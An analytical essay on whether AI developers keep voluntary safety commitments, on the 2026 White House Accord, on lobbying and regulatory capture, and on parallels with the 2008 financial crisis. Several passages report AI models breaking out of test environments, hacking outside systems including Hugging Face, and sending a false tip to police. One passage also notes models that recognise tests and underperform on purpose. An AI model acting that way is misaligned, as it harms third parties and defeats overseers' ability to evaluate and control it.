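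The NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, and its chairman, Ho Nieh, has justified this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. He says INPO's reviews are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". That may be true, but utilities accept such intrusive reviews partly because the NRC can shut down their plants.

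## Have AI developers kept their own safety commitments?

AI developers have mostly kept their promises to publish documents or set up processes, but they have been less reliable about promises that could delay or stop a model's release.

| Commitment | Main promises | Who checks | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House list, 2023 | Test models before release, guard them against theft, publish their limits | No official body | Bad publicity |
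| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Publish a safety framework; stop if risks pass the company's own limits | No official body | Bad publicity |
| Companies' own safety frameworks, 2023 onwards | Test for listed dangers and add safeguards at set thresholds | Mostly the company | Bad publicity; since 2026, fines in some states |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Four layers of controls and audits | An auditor the company hires | None specified |

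### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight promises to President Biden's White House. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies agreed to have staff and outside experts test new models for dangerous behaviour before release, and to publish what the models could and could not do. They also agreed to protect each model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, because a thief who has the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The other promises covered sharing information about risks, helping outsiders report flaws, labelling AI-generated content, and research on social harms and on problems such as cancer.

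The commitments were loosely worded. The promises about particular models applied only to ones more powerful than the best then available, and nobody had defined how much testing was enough, so a company could test a model for a weekend and claim to have kept its word.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made stronger commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to decide what level of risk was intolerable, publish a framework for staying below it, and not develop or release a model if it could not do so. Longterm Wiki notes that these commitments were also unenforceable and that each company chose its own thresholds.

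The companies were supposed to publish their frameworks by February 2025. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks by late 2025. Elon Musk's xAI produced a draft in time, missed its own May deadline for the final version and finished it in August.

Google had a safety framework, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro several weeks before publishing a full safety report. Sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google, which had called the first version "experimental", replied that it was honouring its commitments. It is hard to say who was right, because the commitments did not define what counted as a release or set a deadline for the report.

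### Scoring companies on what they disclose

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful check on the 2023 promises. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises, counting only what each company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 53%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17%. Eleven scored zero on this measure, so the other five must have averaged only a little over 50%.

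These scores measure disclosure, which can differ from conduct. A company with excellent security may say little about it for fear of helping thieves, and would score zero. A company could also score well by publishing a thorough account of tests it had rushed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they are meeting their promises, in a form that outsiders can verify. Without such disclosure, a company that keeps its promises gets little credit, which gives it less reason to keep them.

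Other scorecards are broader. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, has a panel of experts grade developers. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI much more capable than people. The panel graded companies on what it thought they should do, so a low grade does not mean that a company broke a promise.

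The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run by academic researchers, gave developers an average of 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. Changes to the questions may explain some of that fall.

### When a promise becomes expensive

The best-known promise to stop was in Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which said the company would not train or release models beyond certain danger thresholds until it had safeguards to match. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It explained that such commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Mark Thomas, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, 2026).

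In the new version, Anthropic promises to report publicly on risk at regular intervals and to make safety efforts at least as good as its competitors'. It would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Thomas, a Harvard law student who wants Congress to create a compulsory industry body, thinks competition left Anthropic no choice. A company that spends longer on safety releases its models later, loses customers, and may lose the investors who would fund its next model.

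Suppose two developers can each test a new model for one month or three. If both test for the same time, each earns $1 billion from the model. If only one tests for three months, it loses $300 million of business to the other. Testing for only one month also adds $100 million to a developer's own expected losses from accidents, such as lawsuits. Each developer is therefore $200 million better off with the shorter test, whatever its rival does. Both choose it, and each ends up with $900 million instead of the $1 billion it would have made if both had tested for three months.

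A company acting alone would choose the longer test only if the shorter one added more than $300 million to its expected losses. Harm to other people affects the decision only if the company has to pay for it.

This explains why a promise to pause is fragile, but it isn't a complete defence of Anthropic. The company also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise and took credit for it. A promise to pause only matters when pausing would hurt the developer, which is likely to be when competitors are close. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, lists backsliding on safety commitments in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* as a reason not to let developers set their own standards. Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft of the new policy, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

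To its credit, Anthropic changed the policy openly instead of quietly ignoring it. It may also be right that pausing alone would only let less careful companies take the lead. That depends on how much more careful Anthropic is, which outsiders can't easily judge.

OpenAI had already made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its framework so that it could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. That month the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), that some testers were getting days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. This could well be true, since software can run thousands of tests overnight, but people also need time to understand a surprising result. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI their highest score the same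 year, so a company can evidently score well on disclosure while shortening its testing.

A second, more serious report, Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarises a September 2026 New York Times investigation that drew on company emails. According to the investigation, OpenAI executives called for faster model testing, which then went ahead without appropriate security checks. OpenAI also ignored security concerns that staff had raised months before one of its models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

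However, the BBC reported that on 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of a model over safety concerns. If those concerns were the real reason, this is the kind of expensive decision that critics doubt companies will make voluntarily.

### The White House Accord of September 2026

The next day, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a new set of promises, two pages long including the signatures. MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026) gives the document's title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" and its subtitle as "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". News coverage uses both names. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

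Four chief executives signed: Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also signed, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 list but not this one.

The accord followed two other voluntary arrangements that year. In June an executive order created what Liu (2026) calls the first federal review framework for frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August the White House agreed on a framework with the leading developers but did not publish it, and that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Secrecy may protect sensitive test methods, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company is following the framework.

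The accord's terms are public. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes its four layers, which require each company to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure they do not hack other systems
2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems
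3. "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the controls
4. have an independent committee of its board receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and see that the company fixes what they find

The third and fourth layers go beyond the 2023 list. An internal team that finds a problem can take it to directors who do not run the company day to day. That might have helped OpenAI's security staff if their warnings had reached a committee of such directors.

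The auditor is not fully independent, because the company it audits hires it. Credit rating agencies have the same basic conflict of interest under the issuer-pays model. None of the four layers requires a company to publish the auditor's findings or send them to the government. An overly generous AI audit might never be discovered, whereas rating agencies' mistakes became visible when bonds defaulted.

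The auditor also only has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a developer designed an alarm to go off only after a model had broken into three outside systems, an auditor could truthfully report that the alarm worked as intended even if a model had broken into two. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety".

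The accord sets no penalty for companies that break it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI but, as Duball points out, left out the Federal Trade Commission. The commission can treat a company's false public claims as deception, as it did with the privacy-seal company TRUSTe, so it is one of the few federal bodies that could penalize a company for breaking its promises.

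The accord set no dates. On 3 December 2026 the companies agreed some with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a timetable for technical safety controls |
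| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance (an aim only) |

None of these dates had arrived when Stan's article appeared on 6 December, so it was too early to say whether the companies would meet them. Most are easy to meet. A company meets the second by signing a contract, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. If the companies publish the January standards, these will be more informative, because outsiders could then ask whether the controls are strict enough as well as whether they work.

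### Failures that companies reported themselves

The accord mentions hacking because several of the companies' models had recently done it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by the end of September, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. According to Fortune, Anthropic reported in October that a Claude model had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

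The companies deserve some credit for these disclosures. Anthropic could probably have kept quiet, because a police force that receives a bogus tip is unlikely to trace it to an AI company's test. It is less clear how voluntary the disclosures were overall, because California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents since January 2026, and a victim such as Hugging Face may go public anyway.

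Counting disclosures is a poor way to compare companies. A company that has reported nothing may have safer models, or it may not have looked for problems. The company that looks hardest and reports most is likely to get the worst press. OpenAI now faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face hack, and Anthropic has warned prospective investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Legal liability gives companies a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason not to disclose them.

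The Philadelphia case also shows a limit of reporting rules. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident doesn't make the company discover it sooner. Earlier discovery requires someone to monitor what the models do on outside systems, which is the purpose of the accord's first layer.

An article in Fortune (2026) argued in August that the public should not have to hope that a company will choose to disclose a dangerous failure. It proposed mandatory evaluations by outsiders and said that trusted evaluations would let insurers price the risk, as the nuclear utilities' insurer has done.

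### Are voluntary promises a first step or a substitute?

Defenders of voluntary commitments argue that they are faster than law. The Center for Data Innovation made this case for the first White House list in *Starting With Private Sector Commitments Will Help the US* (2023), saying companies and officials can write and revise such promises much faster than legislation. Wildeford gives the fullest version of the argument in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, describing a cycle in which companies try out a practice, the workable parts become normal in the industry, and a legislature makes them compulsory if too few companies follow them.

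Safety frameworks have gone much of the way from voluntary promise to law. Anthropic published its policy in 2023, other companies promised in 2024 to write their own, and California has required large developers to publish theirs since the start of 2026. Without the earlier versions, lawmakers would have had to invent the requirement with little idea of whether companies could meet it. But the law mostly requires developers to have a framework, and each developer still chooses its own thresholds. Promises to pause have not become law in the same way, and Anthropic has dropped the best-known one.

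Wildeford adds that voluntary practices can matter in court before any legislature acts. If most developers test for a certain danger, a person harmed by a developer that didn't can argue that it was negligent. This would make it legally riskier to cut tests short, but short tests would start to look like normal practice if most developers adopted them.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects more to who writes voluntary rules than to their pace. In *The empty national AI policy framework*, he writes that "Power does not regulate itself" and asks whether the companies that control AI or democratic institutions will make the rules for it. His *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* extends the argument to frontier models and the public interest.

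*Governing the AI Transition* (2026) accepts part of the case for flexibility. It warns that legislating while a technology is changing is risky, because lawmakers tend to define the future by what they already know. It still recommends writing rules and expectations, because without them companies act alone and in their own interest. That describes quite well the reasons Anthropic and OpenAI gave for loosening their frameworks, although the companies would say that competition forced them to.

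The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that usually opposes regulation, has given the accord qualified support. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation but says it leaves questions unanswered. He had been harsher about the unpublished framework in August, when he said in a Cato Institute statement, *Cato’s Londoño*, that it would reassure nobody and that the White House had overlooked the question of what the rules were meant to achieve. Opponents of new laws can still want voluntary promises to be public and have a clear purpose.

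The defenders' argument depends on voluntary promises leading to something firmer. The accord's signatories agreed that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and Zuckerberg called it "a start". But Trump continues to oppose federal AI legislation, and Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse. When the threat of an American privacy law faded in 2001, most members of the online advertisers' voluntary scheme soon left it.

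## Are AI developers capturing the rules written for them?

AI developers lobby heavily over the rules written for them, so they partly influence whether governments turn their voluntary promises into law. Some critics accuse the leading companies of entry-barrier capture, saying they want strict rules that would shut out rivals. Others accuse them of weak-rule capture, saying they want weak rules or none.

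### Who makes each charge?

The charge that AI rules would create barriers to entry comes mostly from people who favour light regulation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, bases its version on the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the bans closed their legal competitors. In the AI version, safety campaigners are the Baptists and large developers are the bootleggers. Everyone involved may be sincere, but the rules they support would still burden small firms most.

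R Street thinks competition gives the large developers a motive for capture. It says prices for generative AI, adjusted for quality, have fallen by about 80% since 2023, and that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with another ten close behind. *Law Proofing the Future* argues more broadly against laws written for one technology. It predicts that companies like Google and Facebook will shape such laws, and recommends letting courts apply old, general rules about fraud and harm instead.

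Whether a safety law keeps rivals out depends a lot on which developers it covers. Suppose compliance costs every developer $20 million a year. That would add 2% to the costs of a company that spends $1 billion a year training models, but it would bankrupt a start-up with a budget of $10 million. If the law exempts the start-up, the barrier mostly disappears. New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). That threshold could still burden a challenger that has just grown past it.

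R Street would prefer competing private bodies to set the rules, citing insurers and credit-rating agencies as examples. The rating agencies are a poor example, since before 2008 they competed partly by giving generous ratings to the securities of the banks that paid them.

Campaign-finance watchdogs, safety campaigners and many academics charge that AI developers are using their influence to keep the rules weak. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) argues that a very small group of companies and investors is drowning out a public that wants more protection. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026), Timothy Noah of The New Republic calls President Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but he does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the regulations.

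### What experts told researchers in 2024

In 17 interviews in January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues asked which channels of industry influence mattered most in American AI policy.

| Channel | Interviews that raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Telling officials that rules would lose an "AI arms race" with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Private meetings, dinners and briefings |
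| Academic capture | 10 | Funding university labs that need the companies' computers |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding details of how a company trained its model |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Politicians wanting to be close to famous executives |
| Media capture | 7 | Shaping how journalists cover AI |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | A venture capital firm's pledge to back like-minded candidates |

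Most of the experts worried more about rules that were too weak, or missing, than about rules that were too strict. Only three discussed whether companies use AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted this was happening. One said regulatory barriers to entry do not matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars, because the cost already keeps small firms out. The other said developers had not yet made enough money from their products for that revenue to be worth protecting. The second reason is much weaker now, since by some measures the American AI market has passed $100 billion in revenue this year.

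Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI. But there was very little policy to capture in early 2024, and an absence of rules can itself result from capture. None of the interviewees then worked for developers of general-purpose models, and the study counts opinions about influence rather than cases of it. Donations ranked low in the study, but that ranking predates the industry's large election committees.

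The experts' concern about agenda-setting has held up better. Some feared that voluntary schemes such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would set the agenda for later laws, and California has since built its law around the companies' own safety frameworks. Wei and colleagues say that such agenda-setting is not always harmful, and a legislature may copy a company's practice because it is good.

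### Why 249 instances is not a measure of capture

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies". It reports 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The most common argument against regulation in the articles was that it stifles innovation.

The total depends heavily on how the researchers chose the articles. They drew 25 from a collection they had built of stories about regulation and capture. The other 75 came from Reuters coverage around three AI summits and the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second.

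Many of the 249 instances are also not capture in the sense of industry influence producing bad policy. Disregarding existing law was one of the most common mechanisms, but a company that breaches copyright has not necessarily influenced any regulator. The articles were hard to classify too. Two people read each of the 100 articles, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 and had none in common for 35. They settled the disagreements by discussion.

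Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or whether the mechanisms they list changed any rules. The list is useful to anyone investigating a particular case, but it does not support their statement that policymakers should treat the situation as an emergency.

### Do companies overwhelm regulators with evidence?

Applied to AI, Wagner's theory of information capture predicts that companies will flood agencies with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) looked for signs of this in 2,664 comments that American agencies received on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information.

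Tran and colleagues found that businesses cited less evidence than most other commenters. Among comments of the same length, those from universities, governments, campaign groups and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. The researchers conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

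This is decent evidence that companies are not overwhelming agencies with citations, but it is a weak test of Wagner's theory, because comparing comments of equal length removes much of the effect of volume. Tran and colleagues also left out reports and other supplements that commenters attached, and a company can supply its own test results without citing anything. Because many of the 40 proceedings have not led to a rule, the researchers could not check whose comments changed the outcome.

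Private meetings may matter more than comments. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023.

*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes a subtler route to capture. Tran and colleagues summarise it as showing that technical claims about AI safety can redirect oversight towards voluntary standards that favour the companies. The White House Accord of September 2026 fits this description because it lets each company decide what its controls should achieve. But safety concerns also helped produce binding laws in California and New York, so raising them does not reliably weaken the rules.

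### What the companies spend

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a review of disclosures by the government watchdog POGO. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company.

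Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, gives figures for the first half of the year:

| Company | Federal lobbying, January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about $6.5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | Similar to previous years |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | Nearly tripled |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | Nearly doubled |

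These totals do not show what the companies asked for, because the disclosures report money spent to strengthen a bill the same way as money spent to defeat it. Anthropic, which has publicly supported more regulation than most developers, spent more than OpenAI.

The election money is larger and somewhat easier to interpret. Campaign Legal Center counts more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections. Much of this went to super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. There are two rival networks, which Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes:

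- *Leading the Future* began in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and from investors in OpenAI. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, reports that the super PACs on this side aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.
- *Public First* started a few months later to oppose it, and says it supports tighter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. Anthropic has given millions more to a related non-profit, on condition that the money does not go to elections.

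Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The existence of Public First shows this is an exaggeration.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act. Bores lost in June. The networks then became more cautious, and only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending went to closely contested general-election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis, says that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash.

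Voters may not have known that these campaigns had anything to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior".

The spending did not reliably buy victories. Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost in November, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). New York's law will still take effect in January 2027, even though its author, Bores, was defeated. But the money may have deterred other legislators, and one who quietly dropped a bill to avoid the same fate would leave no record of it.

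### Europe's code and the delayed AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and a code of practice sets out one way to meet them. Independent experts drafted the code with comments from companies, governments and campaigners, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Birhane and colleagues, citing an article by critics of the code, say that the drafters weakened it at each stage until protections for human rights were optional.

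The industry had access to senior officials. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which 77% of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had co-founded the French developer Mistral, lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would exempt the company.

But the companies' access does not show that they caused the changes to the code. Several European governments also wanted lighter rules because they hoped to build their own AI industries. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the final version, but Meta refused, saying that it went beyond what the Act required. If the industry had written the code to suit itself, Meta would probably have signed too, though a diluted code could still have been stricter than Meta wanted.

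Whether the public lost out depends on which risks are given the most weight. The final code still requires developers of the most capable models to assess catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. That might leave people fairly satisfied if they are concerned mainly with those risks, but not if they are concerned mainly with discrimination.

The EU later postponed other parts of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment moved the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028. Birhane and colleagues say the Commission had uncritically adopted the industry's call to simplify the law. The Commission explained the delay by saying that the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready.

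That is a reasonable ground for postponing the law, unless the companies helped to cause it. In 2024, an interviewee at a European think tank suggested to Wei and colleagues that some companies might be deliberately slowing the bodies that write AI standards. But this was one person's suspicion, and testing it would require the standards committees' records.

The postponement was also of limited benefit to frontier developers because it left the duties for general-purpose models in place, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people. Industry probably influenced the postponement, but there is no good evidence yet on how much harm the delay will do or whether the EU would have delayed anyway.

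### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the leading bill already before Congress. In their view, its main weaknesses were that it did not require outside evaluators to have a licence, let the government block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and overrode some state laws. Anthropic said that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

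This attempt at influence fails the first part of the capture test because it has not resulted in any policy. If Congress had passed the draft, whether it counted as capture would depend on what it was compared with. The draft would have improved on existing federal law, which gives the government no clear power to block a dangerous model. But it would have been a step back if it had overridden stronger state laws or taken the place of the rival bill. So Anthropic could truthfully say that it was asking for regulation, while its critics could truthfully accuse it of trying to weaken regulation.

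The draft fits the charge that developers want weak rules better than the charge that they want barriers to entry. A company trying to shut out rivals would want licences and a regulator that can easily refuse them. The weak-rule charge fits even better if developers could have chosen among unlicensed evaluators, as banks once shopped for credit ratings.

There is nothing sinister about a company drafting a bill, as the toy industry's safety standard showed. But consumer groups and doctors now help revise that standard, whereas Anthropic's critics saw its bill only because someone leaked it. Anthropic agreed to change the wording soon after they saw it, which suggests that publishing the draft earlier would have improved it.

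### When "regulatory capture" is a lobbying slogan

In November 2026 Amodei proposed federal legislation for frontier developers, including mandatory outside testing and a pause before a much stronger model helps build its successor. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Congress has not enacted it, so his charge is a prediction about the plan's effects.

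There is a serious case for the prediction. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, had backed Amodei's more general call in September for a slowdown. If every leading developer has to slow down, each can spend less without falling behind the others, much as members of a cartel all gain by producing less. Compulsory testing would also add a fixed cost, which large companies can bear more easily than small ones.

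However, a compulsory pause would bind whichever company had the strongest model and give its competitors time to catch up, so it would be odd for a leader to ask for one if it mainly wanted to protect its lead. Anthropic's lobbying over the details would be better evidence than arguments about its motives. Sacks's case would be stronger if Anthropic pressed for the rules to cover small developers that pose little risk, and weaker if it pressed for a high threshold that exempted them.

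Wei and colleagues question whether some companies and investors are sincere when they allege capture, because the accusations seem to serve their own interests. Their examples include 2023 statements by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders Campaign Legal Center now lists among the industry's main political donors. As Wallach complained, an accusation of capture lets opponents of a rule avoid having to show that the rule is bad. An accuser with something to gain can still be right, and Anthropic has interests too. It markets itself as the careful developer, so rules that require care would cost it less than they would cost a careless competitor.

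These quarrels are a reason to doubt that the AI industry is capturing its rules as a single group. AI developers have funded opposing political networks and split over the European code, whereas Carpenter and Moss expected firms to unite behind weaker rules. These divisions give legislators who want stricter rules at least one wealthy ally, and give each company a reason to expose what the others are doing.

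The rivals are not divided on every issue. Blocking state AI rules is a central aim of the super PACs on OpenAI's side, and Anthropic's draft would also have overridden some of those rules. Capture that produces weak rules is more likely where the rivals' interests overlap like this, because fewer people with money have a reason to object.

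## Where does the comparison between finance and AI hold, and where does it fail?

Many people who distrust AI developers' safety promises cite 2008 as their reason. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Before 2008, finance had certain features that made self-regulation fail.
2. AI development has the same features.
3. So self-regulation will probably fail in AI too.

The comparison between finance and AI holds only if the features they share caused self-regulation to fail in finance. Five features plausibly contributed to that failure: outsiders could not judge the products, cautious firms were at a competitive disadvantage, other people bore the losses, firms measured their own risks, and some firms could decline oversight.

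The 2008 crisis is also weaker evidence against self-regulation than people often assume, because banks under compulsory supervision did about as badly as the investment banks in the SEC's voluntary programme. It is better evidence that weak oversight fails, whoever runs it.

### Different lessons from the same industry

The most thorough comparison is *Regulatory governance of the digital economy* (Paech and Cohen, 2026), a working paper for the OECD. It draws on 18 case studies from the 2008 crisis and the later rise of digital finance, according to LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026). The paper identifies six problems: regulators knew less than the firms, and they struggled to recognise risks to the whole system, keep rules up to date, intervene before practices became entrenched, make rules effective, and coordinate across borders.

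Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, draws these lessons:

- Regulators should require firms to report risks before a crisis. Before 2008, some $60 trillion of bank-like activity took place almost entirely out of their sight.
- They need the power to act on a forecast of harm, without waiting for the harm itself.
- Rules should depend on what a product does and not what it is called. AIG's swaps, for example, worked like insurance but escaped the rules for it.
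- Authorities should plan for emergencies in advance, as they had by the time Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023.

These are sensible lessons about finance. But because the case studies all come from finance, they can't show that AI is similar enough for the lessons to apply. And Paech and Cohen are writing about the whole digital economy, not just frontier developers.

INSEAD Knowledge's *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, written soon after the first White House commitments of 2023, calls self-regulation "required, but insufficient". It recommends independent watchdogs inside companies, with regulators and auditors outside them. It also recommends that regulators collaborate more closely with large technology firms, because the firms know much more than the regulators do. Such collaboration is risky. Supervisors at the New York Fed worked closely with banks for the same reason, and some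 of them thought this had made supervision too deferential.

In *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, Gruver (2026), a retired Goldman Sachs partner, takes a more favourable view of self-regulation in finance. He credits the supervised self-regulatory organizations that grew out of a 1934 law with protecting investors without stifling competition. That may be right, but FINRA, one of these organizations, regulates brokers, and much of the risk that mattered in 2008 was in mortgage lenders, rating agencies and other parts of the banking groups. Steele (2026), in a Roosevelt Institute article on the lessons of financial crises for AI, accepts that such bodies could be part of AI regulation but not all of it.

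Some comparisons with 2008 are about AI companies' finances rather than the safety of their models. Schiff (2026), in *No AI company is too big to fail*, warns that AI companies are paying for data centres with opaque debt, and that a crash could damage the whole economy. Common Dreams' *The Price of Deregulation* (2026) combines this warning with a complaint that Washington is asking AI companies to police themselves. Financial risk and weak safety oversight are largely separate problems, since a developer with no debt could still release a dangerous model.

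### Testing the shared features

Outsiders can judge some aspects of an AI model quite well. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that public benchmarks measure how often models make things up, and that reviewers quickly notice bad code. Anyone can also put thousands of questions to a released model, whereas AAA ratings weren't tested until the housing market crashed. Outsiders have a much harder time assessing rare dangers and models that a developer uses only internally. Researchers have also found that some models can recognise a test and deliberately underperform, a problem finance never had because a mortgage bond doesn't change its behaviour when an analyst examines it.

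Competition encourages some kinds of caution and discourages others. Trout expects it to improve safety where failures are frequent and visible, because a developer that stops its model from inventing facts will win customers. A developer wins few customers by preventing a catastrophe that may never happen. In a survey of machine-learning experts that Trout cites, 70% wanted safety research to have higher priority. This evidence may be biased, since researchers often want more research and Trout works for a company that insures AI risks. But the developers' own explanations for loosening their safety frameworks support the same conclusion.

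Harm to third parties is a problem in both industries because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a developer has $50 billion, and each year there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that its model causes $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is only $50 million. It would refuse to spend $100 million a year to remove the risk, even though that would save the public far more. Trout was surprised to conclude that the race for market share seemed to distort the AI industry more than this limit on losses. The largest technology companies could pay a $20 billion claim, and Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if their companies had to keep that much cash in reserve.

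The parallel is closest where firms measure their own risks. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes rules modelled on bank capital requirements, under which riskier models would need stronger safeguards. One of the proposed measures is:

**risk score = computing power used in training × autonomy × reach**

Autonomy and reach are scored from 0 to 1. If a developer scores its model's reach at 0.2 when an independent evaluator would score it at 0.4, the developer halves the risk score and needs fewer safeguards. German banks' default estimates were too low when those estimates set their capital requirements, and developers would have a similar incentive to score their models too low.

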